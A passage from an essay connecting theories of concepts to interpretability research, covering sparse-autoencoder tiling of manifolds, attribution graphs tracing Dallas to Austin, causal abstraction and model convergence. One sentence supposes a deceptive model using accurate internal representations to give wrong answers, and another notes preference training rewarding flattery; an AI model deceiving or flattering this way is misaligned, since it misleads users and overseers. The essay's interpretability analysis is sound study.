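A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that they can handle even a true curve, because enough directions can cover it. The sparsity penalty encourages this. On a circle of radius 1, two latents whose directions are at right angles can together rebuild any point on the quarter-circle between them, but the point halfway along needs both at a strength of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A single latent pointing straight at it needs a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. If the dictionary has room for 30 latents spaced evenly around the circle, every point is within 6 degrees of one of them, and using only the nearest gives a squared error of at most about 0.01.

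Bhalla and colleagues distinguish this local solution, which they call tiling, from global capture, where a few latents span the flat space that contains the manifold and the same few represent every point on it. Tiling is either shattering, where each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and is rarely active with the others, or dilution, where many redundant latents cover overlapping stretches.

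They first tested TopK autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, with four present at a time. Global capture was best when the autoencoder used about four latents per input. Unrelated groups of latents shared each manifold when it used fewer, and the manifolds became diluted when it used many more.

They then trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B and examined how the autoencoders represented weekdays, years, colours, temperatures and other concepts. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving well after they had used as many latents as the manifold had dimensions, so the autoencoders had not captured the manifold globally. Single latents responded to short, overlapping stretches of it. Most of the autoencoders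 represented years with some latents for the last digit, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders were mostly in the diluted state.

Sparse autoencoders can rebuild curved shapes, as the defender says, but the dictionary doesn't represent the concept as a single unit. A list of latents for "cold", "mild" and "hot" has no entry for temperature and doesn't record that mild lies between the other two. A researcher who labels latents one at a time may take each piece for a separate concept, which could account for some cases of feature splitting. Steering is also harder, because increasing one latent pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. The loss may be smaller for the weekdays, because if nothing lies between the days, seven latents leave out only their order and the fact that they belong together.

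Researchers can recover some of this information afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues recorded which latents were active on each input and fitted a model of how strongly each pair tended to be active together or apart, controlling for all other latents. Latents that tile the same manifold tend to have strong positive or negative links. Grouping latents by these links recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which represented measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Grouping them by how similar their directions were, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

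Hindupur and colleagues claimed that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all". Their artificial clusters support this for single latents, but in Llama the shapes were still present in the combined activity of many latents. The choice of method may therefore affect whether a reader would notice a concept in the dictionary more than whether the concept is represented there at all. The spread of a shape across many latents may also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues found that different autoencoders had quite different latents but represented positions on a given manifold in very similar ways, as one would expect if each had divided the same curve among its latents differently.

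### Concepts as points

Dictionary entries can be points instead of directions, as in SpaDE. Its encoder's prototypes are also points, and its weights add up to 1, so every reconstruction lies between the dictionary's points. Enough of these points can follow any curve closely.

Representing concepts as points becomes difficult when a model adds concepts together. Suppose each activation vector is the sum of one of seven weekday vectors and one of ten colour vectors. A dictionary of directions needs only 17 latents, one for each day and one for each colour. If the dictionary uses points instead, it needs about 70 landmarks, because a red Monday and a blue Monday are in different places, and no landmark represents Monday alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which may help explain why SpaDE reconstructed Llama's activations so poorly.

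Gärdenfors's theory avoids this problem because a concept has a separate region in each domain, whereas SpaDE treats the whole activation space as one domain. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes a structure closer to Gärdenfors's for the vision model DINO. Each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention module, outputs a weighted average of several vectors, which always lies between them, and the model adds the outputs of different heads. One part of a picture could then be near "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures, and each concept would be a convex region. Autoencoders can also group latents from the start, so that researchers don't have to group them afterwards. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that block-sparse methods, which switch latents on and off in groups, capture the manifolds of visual concepts.

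## Is a concept fixed by what the model infers with it?

According to inferential-role theory, a state is the concept of Texas only if the model uses it to draw suitable conclusions, such as that someone who lives in Texas lives in the United States. Knowing where the state is in activation space would therefore not explain what makes it that concept. Circuit analysis comes closest to testing whether a model uses a state this way, because it traces how one internal state leads to another.

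### Meaning as a role in inference

The theory is most convincing for logical words. *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (Ludwig, 1994) sets out Christopher Peacocke's account of "and". A person has this concept if they find three inferences primitively compelling, which means that they don't derive them from anything else and don't need to. The inferences are from *p* and *q* separately to "*p* and *q*", from "*p* and *q*" to *p*, and from "*p* and *q*" to *q*. Someone who meets these conditions has nothing more to learn about what "and" means. Atomists have a harder time with such words, because nothing in the world is an "and" that could cause a representation of it.

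Block points out that scientific terms also come in groups. Students of Newton's mechanics learn the terms "force", "mass" and "momentum" by using them together to solve problems, rather than from separate definitions.

Defenders of the theory add that responding to things in the world is not enough to have concepts of them. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature but understands nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to have the concept of red, a person must also know that red things are coloured and not blue. Inferential roles can also separate concepts that refer to the same thing. Someone may accept that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does, because the two concepts lead them to different conclusions. Fodor had to explain such differences by something other than content.

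Hilary Putnam raised a difficulty for the theory by describing a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there would make the same inferences about "water" as we do, but they would be thinking about XYZ. Some theorists reply that meaning has two factors, an inferential role inside the head and a separate relation to what the word refers to. Gilbert Harman keeps a single role but extends it beyond the body to include what causes a thought and the actions that follow from it. On either view, studying a network's internal circuits can reveal only part of what its states mean.

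### What a model infers and what it should infer

Harman, Block and Peacocke explain content by the inferences a thinker makes or is disposed to make. Robert Brandom explains it by the inferences a thinker ought to make or is entitled to make. An experiment can measure the kind of causal role Harman and Block describe, but not the normative role Brandom describes.

The difference shows when someone makes a mistake. Block discusses a person who says that 57 + 65 = 5. That person may mean addition and be wrong, but would give the same answer if they meant an operation that differs from addition only for these two numbers and were right. Similarly, suppose a model always treats Sydney as the capital of Australia. A circuit would show a strong link from "capital of Australia" to "Sydney", and nothing in the circuit would mark the link as an error. On Brandom's view, the model has made a mistake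 about the capital because anyone who uses the phrase is committed to the answer "Canberra".

A defender of causal roles can appeal to how thinkers correct themselves. If the model withdraws the answer "Sydney" when someone asks it to check, that withdrawal is also part of the concept's causal role, and researchers can test for it. Block reports the worry that two people who mean different operations might still correct themselves in exactly the same ways.

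If content depends on norms, a language model needs to get them from somewhere. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models and look to training on human feedback. In this training, people choose between pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give the chosen answers higher scores by minimising

L = −(average of log σ(r₁ − r₂)),

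where r₁ is the score of the answer that people preferred and r₂ the score of the other. The language model then learns to give high-scoring answers. However, the formula records only which answer people preferred. It treats an answer that they liked because it followed from the premises in the same way as one they liked because it flattered them.

Beckmann and Queloz describe two easier routes to norms. Some philosophers require only that other people can judge whether a concept has been applied correctly, and people judge models' answers all the time. Others say that a state can be in error once it has the function of representing something. They add that training can give a model's states functions, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. On either view, a model can be wrong about Texas, but researchers would have to look outside the circuit to find out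 when it is wrong.

### How to trace a circuit

Circuit analysis usually starts with one narrow task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". If the second sentence begins with "Juana" instead, the answer should be "Kristi".

To find the parts responsible, researchers run both versions and copy the activation of one component, such as an attention head, from the first run into the second. Let *d* be the model's score for "Juana" minus its score for "Kristi". The effect of the replacement is

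effect = (*d* after the replacement − *d* in the second run) / (*d* in the first run − *d* in the second run)

An effect of 0 means the component made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the first answer. If *d* is 3 in the first run, −3 in the second and 0 after the replacement, the effect is 0.5.

Researchers repeat this for other components, then for the connections between them, to trace how information reaches the output. They prune whatever has little effect. Finally, they test the remaining circuit by checking whether the behaviour persists when they switch off everything else, or disappears when they switch off the circuit.

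### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin or worked out the state first.

They began by replacing the blocks that transform each token's vector with a more readable substitute, which had learned to imitate the blocks' output using 30 million dictionary features. They added extra nodes for whatever the substitute got wrong on this prompt, and kept the model's attention as it had been in the original run. With the attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

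input to feature *t* = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + … + constant

Here a₁ is the activation of node 1, and w₁ₜ is the strength of its connection to *t*. Each term is one link in a diagram called an attribution graph.

The full graph is too large to read. To prune it, the researchers scaled the links into each node so that their sizes added up to 1 and put them in a matrix *A*. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … gives each node's total influence on every later node, along paths of any length. They typically kept the smallest set of nodes that accounted for 80% of the influence on the output, and grouped related features by hand.

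In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that prompt the model to name a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". A weaker link runs directly from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to infer the answer and also partly recall it.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed a group of features, the groups that depended on it in the graph usually weakened. They also switched off the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although features for places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly. A memorised link between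 Dallas and Austin could not explain these answers. They are good evidence that the model represents the state as a separate step and passes it to a general process for finding capitals.

Attribution graphs don't usually give such clear results. Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. Failing to find a clear graph is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't make an inference.

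The nodes are dictionary features, so faults in the dictionary also affect the graph. Absorption could keep a general Texas feature from activating on "Houston" if a more specific feature activated instead, and the graph would then seem to skip the state. If the dictionary had split a curve such as temperature into pieces, the graph would show each piece as a separate node. More fundamentally, the method requires choosing the concepts before examining any inferences between them. An inferential-role theorist would expect the inferences to help decide which features belong to the same concept. Grouping features by hand does a little of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues traced the same kind of question about capitals through individual neurons, which avoided the dictionary, but they too had to choose the units first.

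### Do the Texas features represent Texas?

Several philosophers have proposed tests for when an internal state represents something. They concentrate on what the state does in the system, so a circuit can provide much of the evidence. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a state *R* to represent a feature *z* of the world or of the input:

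- *R* carries information about *z*.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *z*, which survives small changes in circumstances.
- *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman measures information by how much knowing *z* reduces uncertainty about *R*:

I(*R*, *z*) = H(*R*) − H(*R* | *z*)

H is entropy, which is higher when a variable's possible values are closer to equally likely. Suppose half of a set of prompts are about Texas, and the Texas features are on for 90% of those and 10% of the others. The features carry about 0.53 bits of information about whether a prompt is about Texas, of a possible 1 bit. Almost everything carries some information about almost everything else, which is why Yetman needs the other conditions. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory,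 but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses it to do anything that depends on ink.

The Texas features do well on most of these conditions. They respond to Dallas, and replacing them changes the answer as one would expect if they represented the state, which also shows that they play a causal part. Their robustness is less certain, because a single prompt shows little about other wordings or about questions on the state's governor or neighbours.

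Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The last requirement separates representing a property from merely responding to it. The substitution test fits this requirement well, because with the California features switched on, Claude answers a prompt about Dallas as if Dallas were in California.

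Beckmann and Queloz describe a stricter requirement from Iwan Williams, that the way a system exploits a state must explain the system's success at a task. Yetman disagrees, because someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will get lost in a consistent way but still has a map of Toronto. The dispute makes no difference in the Texas example, since "Austin" is the right answer. It would matter for a model that used an accurate representation to give wrong answers, as a deceptive model might.

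Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are concepts. An inferential-role theorist would ask what else the model infers from the Texas features, and how many of those inferences are required for it to have the concept of Texas.

### Which inferences count?

Claude presumably makes thousands of inferences about Texas, for example that it is a state, that it has a long border with Mexico and that its summers are hot. If all of them fix the concept, two people share it only if they agree about everything connected with Texas. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, say that nobody could then share a belief with anyone else, translate a sentence or change their mind. Two models would also have different concepts of Texas if any of their inferences about it differed, and so would one model before and after further training.

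The obvious alternative is to count only the inferences that hold because of meaning. That might include inferring that Texas is a state, and would exclude inferring that its summers are hot. But Quine argued that nobody can separate such inferences from the rest without circular reasoning.

Fodor and Lepore also object that inferential roles, like prototypes, do not combine. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things but only ten brown cows, and that nine of the brown cows are dangerous and nothing else is. Then "dangerous" follows with a probability of 0.9% from either "cow" or "brown" alone, but 90% from "brown cow". Nobody could work out the 90% from the two 0.9% figures.

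Block replies that a theorist can leave the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" out of the meaning, but this again requires a way to choose which inferences count. A holist can instead let the role of "brown" include what follows from every sentence that contains it, including those about brown cows. Roles then combine trivially, but the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" becomes part of the meaning of "brown".

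Two other replies avoid Quine's distinction. Paul Horwich holds that the inferences that fix a concept are those that explain the rest of a word's use. Someone might infer that Dallas is in the United States because Dallas is in Texas and Texas is a US state, and on Horwich's view the more basic inferences have the better claim to fix the concepts. Others require only that people have similar concepts, not identical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that two people have similar concepts only if they share many inferences, and they share an inference only if they share the concepts in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* describes growing confidence over recent decades that some version of Quine's distinction will work.

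Circuit researchers also have to decide which connections to keep when they prune a graph. Suppose three routes carry 70%, 20% and 10% of the influence on an answer. A researcher who keeps the strongest routes until they account for at least 80% of the influence will keep two, while one who requires 95% will keep all three. Nothing in the model determines which threshold is right, so the claim that the model uses two routes depends partly on the researcher's choice.

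A better threshold would not settle the philosophers' question, because pruning ranks links by how much they affect an answer. The link from Dallas to Texas is strong, but it reflects a fact of geography. If Texas had ceded Dallas to Oklahoma, the word "Dallas" would still mean the same thing. The link from "red" to "coloured" might be weak on most prompts because answers seldom depend on it, yet it is much more plausibly part of the concept.

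Horwich's proposal might be easier to test. Researchers could compare graphs for many prompts and look for recurring links that many other inferences depend on. The link from Texas to being a state might qualify, because the Texas features produced different kinds of answer only if other parts of the model treated them as standing for a state. This would give a principled cut-off for explanation, even if it didn't match everyone's idea of meaning.

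### When any network fits any algorithm

The substitution test compares Claude with a simple algorithm: find the city's state, then find that state's capital. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such comparisons, partly so that researchers don't tell "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The comparison needs an alignment map φ, which turns a layer's activation vector *h* into a new list of numbers. Researchers assign some of these numbers to each variable in the algorithm, such as the state, and then carry out an interchange intervention:

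1. Run the model on the prompts about Dallas and Oakland, and calculate φ(*h*) for each.
2. In the list for Dallas, replace the numbers for the state with those from the list for Oakland.
3. Use the inverse map φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation vector, and let the model finish.
4. Change the state to California in the algorithm, which then gives "Sacramento", and check whether the model agrees.

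Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such cases in which the model and the algorithm give the same output. Researchers commonly train φ to maximize this accuracy, but allow it only to rotate or reflect the space. Each variable then has its own set of directions, in line with the linear representation hypothesis. A variable can have several directions, so this restriction would not exclude the circle of weekdays.

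Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some φ gives perfect accuracy under a few weak conditions. The possible inputs must form a finite or infinite list, as strings of text do. Each layer must preserve all information about the input, and every output must be reachable from each layer. The network must also have enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

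The proof works because φ can act like a lookup table. Every input has its own activation vector, so φ can distinguish all the inputs. Swapping numbers between two lists usually produces a list that no ordinary input would produce, so the inverse map can send that list to whichever activation vector makes the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, with both pairs matching or both not matching, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). With a linear map, the network matched the expected algorithm well in its early layers but much less well in the third, which would suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find early on. With a flexible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

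They repeated this with the sentences about Juana and Kristi, using Pythia language models of four sizes. The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. The untrained models could not do the task, so the theorem did not apply to them, and the perfect match must have come from what the map itself had learned.

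This is a problem for inferential-role theory as well as for the method. If we can find any pattern of inference in any network by choosing the right φ, then the theory gives us as much reason to attribute a concept to an untrained model as to a trained one. The theory needs some limit on what counts as a network's causal role.

One reply is to keep φ linear. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. So linear maps passed a test that flexible ones failed. But researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that a model stores non-linearly, and those who allow non-linear maps have no principled way to decide how much non-linearity to permit. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

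Another reply is that a good map should work on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that what a system computes is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Still, the trained maps scored well on held-out examples of the same kind, so an ordinary test set is too easy. A harder test might use new sentence structures, or a different task that needs the same variable.

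Researchers can also borrow controls from probing, where a powerful probe can likewise learn a task by itself. One control is to run every analysis on an untrained copy of the model, which would have revealed the problem with the flexible maps. Attribution graphs are less vulnerable to this problem because nobody trains them to match a chosen algorithm. Their links come from the substitute's weights, and the substitution test on Claude used a few recognisable features instead of a map fitted to produce the answer.

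### The evidence that different claims need

Interpretability papers often draw causal conclusions from evidence that cannot support them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence for one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In their example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that it will withstand new attempts to get around it.

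Applied to the Texas features, and extended to the claims that inferential-role theorists care about, the ladder looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The features carry information about the state | They predict the state in new texts | Whether the model uses them |
| Changing them changes the answer | Substitutions across a set of prompts | Whether other routes exist, and what happens on other prompts |
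| On this prompt, California features would have led to "Sacramento" | The same prompt, run again with that change | Whether the same holds for other prompts |
| They have the causal role of the concept of Texas | Substitutions across many kinds of question, such as governors, neighbours and time zones | Which of these inferences the concept requires |
| The model uses the concept correctly | A standard for which inferences it ought to make | Whose standard applies |

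Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further controlled data, because they concern changes that nobody made. A doctor can't go back and give a patient a different drug, but researchers can rerun a model on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed. However, each run checks only one change on one prompt.

Circuit researchers usually have evidence from interventions, in which they switch off a circuit and observe that the behaviour changes. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not show that the circuit is the only one responsible. In the Dallas example, suppressing the Texas features would leave a second route in place, the weaker direct link from Dallas to "Austin".

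## Is a concept fixed by its differences from other concepts?

Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916) separates two things that people call a word's meaning, its signification and its value. The French "mouton" and the English "sheep" can have the same signification, because speakers can use either word for the same animal. But they differ in value, because English has a separate word for the meat, "mutton", while French uses "mouton" for both.

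Saussure compared words to coins. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, you need to know how much bread it buys and how it compares with a one-franc piece. Similarly, a word stands for an idea and also contrasts with other words. The French terms "redouter", "craindre" and "avoir peur" all concern fear and limit one another's meanings, so if "redouter" disappeared, its content would pass to the other two. Saussure also held that ideas are not distinct until a language divides them up. He partly based this on the fact that words often lack exact equivalents in other languages. French "louer", for instance, means both to rent a house from someone and to rent it out, while German has a verb for each.

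These examples don't establish the stronger claim. An atomist can say that "mouton" and "sheep" differ because only "mouton" applies to meat, which is a difference in how the words relate to the world. French speakers can also tell a sheep from a chop without two words for them.

### Nearness instead of coordinates

The modern differential view keeps Saussure's idea that relations between words fix their meanings. The relation that matters is likeness, whereas for Harman and Brandom it is inference. Grindrod, J.D. Porter and Nat Hansen defend the view in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, starting from models that represent a word by counting which other words occur near it. In their toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing", so its vector is [50, 77, 3]. The vector for "cat" is [48, 4, 2], and the one for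 "bird" is [0, 10, 47]. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

cos(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

This gives 0.61 for dog and cat, 0.21 for dog and bird, and 0.06 for cat and bird.

On the differential view, the meaning of "dog" lies in relations like these rather than in the coordinates [50, 77, 3]. Rotating the whole space would change the coordinates but preserve all lengths and angles, and therefore all cosine similarities and straight-line distances. Rotation can change city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. For example, the city-block distance from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it is about 1.41. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen mistakenly say that rotation preserves this distance too.

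Saussure made a similar point about chess. If a knight goes missing from the set, players can replace it with any object, as long as they treat that object as a knight. If the view is right, a concept's content also doesn't depend on whether a model represents it with one neuron or with many.

The success of models built this way does not establish the view. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, distinguishes a weak reading of the idea behind them, on which a word's meaning correlates with how people use the word, from a strong reading, on which the pattern of use is the meaning. Similarities between word vectors closely match people's ratings of how similar the words are, but both readings predict this. On the weak reading, people might use "dog" and "cat" in similar ways because dogs and cats are similar animals.

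### Does every new text change every meaning?

One worry is that nobody would share concepts if every inference helped determine what a concept is. The same worry applies to relations of likeness, since any new text might change the meaning of every word. Philosophers call this the instability objection.

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen tested how unstable such models are. They first built a count model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only about 5,300 different ones. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words. For a larger test, they trained word2vec on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, then trained it again on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 15% more words.

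| Word | Uses before | Uses added | Nearest neighbours before | Nearest neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "glass" | 2 | 5 | chandeliers, prisms, brocade | saucer, waiter, table |
| "know" | 1,405 | 3 | understand, it, see | understand, it, see |
| "atomism" | 9 | 662 | hermeneutics, marxian, literalism | hermeneutics, literalism, dialectical |
| "can" | very common | very common | could, must, will | could, must, will |

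Hemingway's story takes place in a café, and "glass" lost all nine of its nearest neighbours. "Know" kept its nine in the same order, and "can" kept all ten, with only the last two changing places. Stability therefore seems to depend on how often people already use a word, which is plausible for real languages too, since a word that someone has met twice can easily change its meaning for them.

The result for "atomism" is harder to interpret. The word kept seven of its ten neighbours even though its uses increased more than seventyfold. Word2vec starts from random weights, so some of the changes could be noise. Training it twice on the same text would show how much. Four words are too few to show how stable a whole vocabulary is.

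The experiments also don't fully answer the objection. The similarity between "know" and every other word compared changed slightly. Its similarity to "understand", for example, rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. "Know" kept its meaning only if such small changes don't count as a change in meaning, so the defence relies on meanings being similar enough rather than identical.

### Would similar meanings be enough?

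Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. Part of the purpose of a theory of meaning is to specify when a sentence is true. Being in a coma is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Small differences also affect what people do. Someone who wants a diamond doesn't want a convincing imitation. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, and much of the purpose of a mind is to tell the two apart.

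On the differential view, diamonds and imitations aren't interchangeable, because the two concepts have different neighbours. It is harder to decide, on this view, whether two people are both thinking about diamonds if their concepts of a diamond have slightly different neighbours.

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen offer two answers. The first is that communication may succeed by degrees. Suppose you tell a cook that you like peas, and the cook serves marrowfat peas, which you dislike. The two of you understood "peas" differently all along, but you didn't notice until the food arrived. The second is that researchers could find out how much similarity is enough by observing when people complain of being misunderstood. Both answers work better for communication than for truth, since whether Nixon is dead doesn't depend on how well two people understand each other.

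Fodor and Lepore also object that similarity depends on a choice of dimensions. Two faces might be close together in a space with a dimension for nose width, but far apart if that dimension were for the person's weight instead. In reply, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen point out that the dimensions of a language model come from patterns of word use and don't stand for properties that someone selected. Researchers can choose the number of dimensions by testing how well the model performs.

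The last objection is that people may use different dimensions. Suppose one person thinks of rocks only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Another uses these dimensions and a fourth for how alive a thing is, and believes that rocks are livelier than turtles. They agree about rocks on the three shared dimensions, but their concepts of a rock don't seem similar. Comparing neighbours instead of coordinates gives the plausible result that the concepts differ, because the second person's rocks would lie closer to animals and further from bricks than the first person's.

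However, comparing concepts by their neighbours raises the same problem as comparing them by their inferences. Two people who both place rocks near bricks agree about rocks only if they already mean the same by "brick". Grindrod, Porter and Hansen matched words by their spelling, but the internal states of two neural networks have no shared spelling, so researchers need another way to match them.

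### Comparing models through shared inputs

The usual solution is to give both networks the same inputs. In representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, researchers record each system's response to every item in a set, then calculate how much the responses to each pair of items differ. With 100 pictures, this gives a table of 4,950 differences for each system. They then measure how strongly the two tables correlate. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) explains that such a table leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can compare a brain with a network even though no neuron in one corresponds to a unit in the other.

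Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, treat a table of this kind as a definition of meaning. They define the differential meaning of a set of symbols as the distances between every pair of them, given a way to represent the symbols and a way to measure distance. They trace the idea to Saussure.

Relative representations put the same idea to practical use. Researchers choose some inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to them:

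*r*(*x*) = [cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₘ)]

Here *x* is the model's vector for an input, and *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are its vectors for the anchors. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights often arrange inputs in much the same way, but with one arrangement rotated relative to the other. Their ordinary vectors look unrelated, but their relative representations nearly match, because rotating the vectors together doesn't change their cosine similarities.

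This lets researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that this has worked for networks with different starting weights and different designs, and even for networks trained on different languages, with translated texts as anchors. Such a combination is better evidence than a high correlation, because the second network has to do its task using only the first network's similarities. But the method needs suitable anchors, and *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), which introduced it, calls for more research on how the choice of anchors affects what the representations can express.

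Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that matching similarities can also mislead researchers who use representational similarity analysis to study how a system works. Suppose every animal in a set of pictures stands on grass and every vehicle is on a road. A network that recognises objects and one that recognises only backgrounds could then produce nearly the same table of differences. The car probe that responded to roads had the same problem, and researchers can reduce it in the same way, by including animals on roads and vehicles on grass.

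### How far do different models agree?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as AI models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. One measure of convergence compares nearest neighbours. Let Nᴬ(*i*) be the *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in model A, and Nᴮ(*i*) its *k* nearest neighbours in model B. The overlap between the models is

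S(A, B) = average over all items *i* of |Nᴬ(*i*) ∩ Nᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

If *k* is 3 and the models share two of an item's three neighbours, that item scores 2/3. The score depends only on which items are neighbours, not on how far away they are.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for convergence was an artefact. Many similarity measures give higher scores to models whose activation vectors have more dimensions, even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that each caption was paired with the wrong picture, and counted only agreement above the level that nearly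 all the shuffled comparisons stayed below.

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. Before the correction, a widely used measure based on the similarities between all pairs of items had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After the correction, this fell to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Models also didn't agree on the distances between nearby items. The researchers conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

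Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure uses only nearby items and ignores distances, while the others use all items and depend on distances. They therefore added a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that each pair of models shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and agreement again tended to increase with capability.

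The tree measure is not fully independent of the neighbour measure, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each item and its single nearest neighbour. Two models with the same nearest neighbours must therefore share many links. This may partly explain why the two measures were so closely correlated (0.968), and it makes the result weaker evidence that the models' overall arrangements match.

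Junwon You and colleagues also tested what happens when models have to agree on distances. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / τ)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ is stricter. With τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for only 0.39. At that setting, the neighbour measure kept 39.2% of its original score and the tree measure 34.9%. With τ = 0.01, they kept less than 6%. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a stricter test always lowers the score. It is more telling that agreement also rose less with capability as the test became stricter.

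These findings fit Grindrod, Porter and Hansen's version of the differential view, which relies on neighbours, better than Stine and Deitrick's, which uses all the distances. But the support is limited. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance overlap is only about 1%, so models can agree far more than chance and still disagree about most neighbours. The items were also whole captions and pictures, and agreement about those doesn't show that models agree about the single concepts in them.

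### Can dictionary features join the network?

Grindrod extends the differential view to the features that sparse autoencoders find. He proposes that these features are units of meaning alongside words, having argued that they are not the parts of word meanings. Similar features tend to have similar directions, so they could be extra nodes in the same network of similarities as words.

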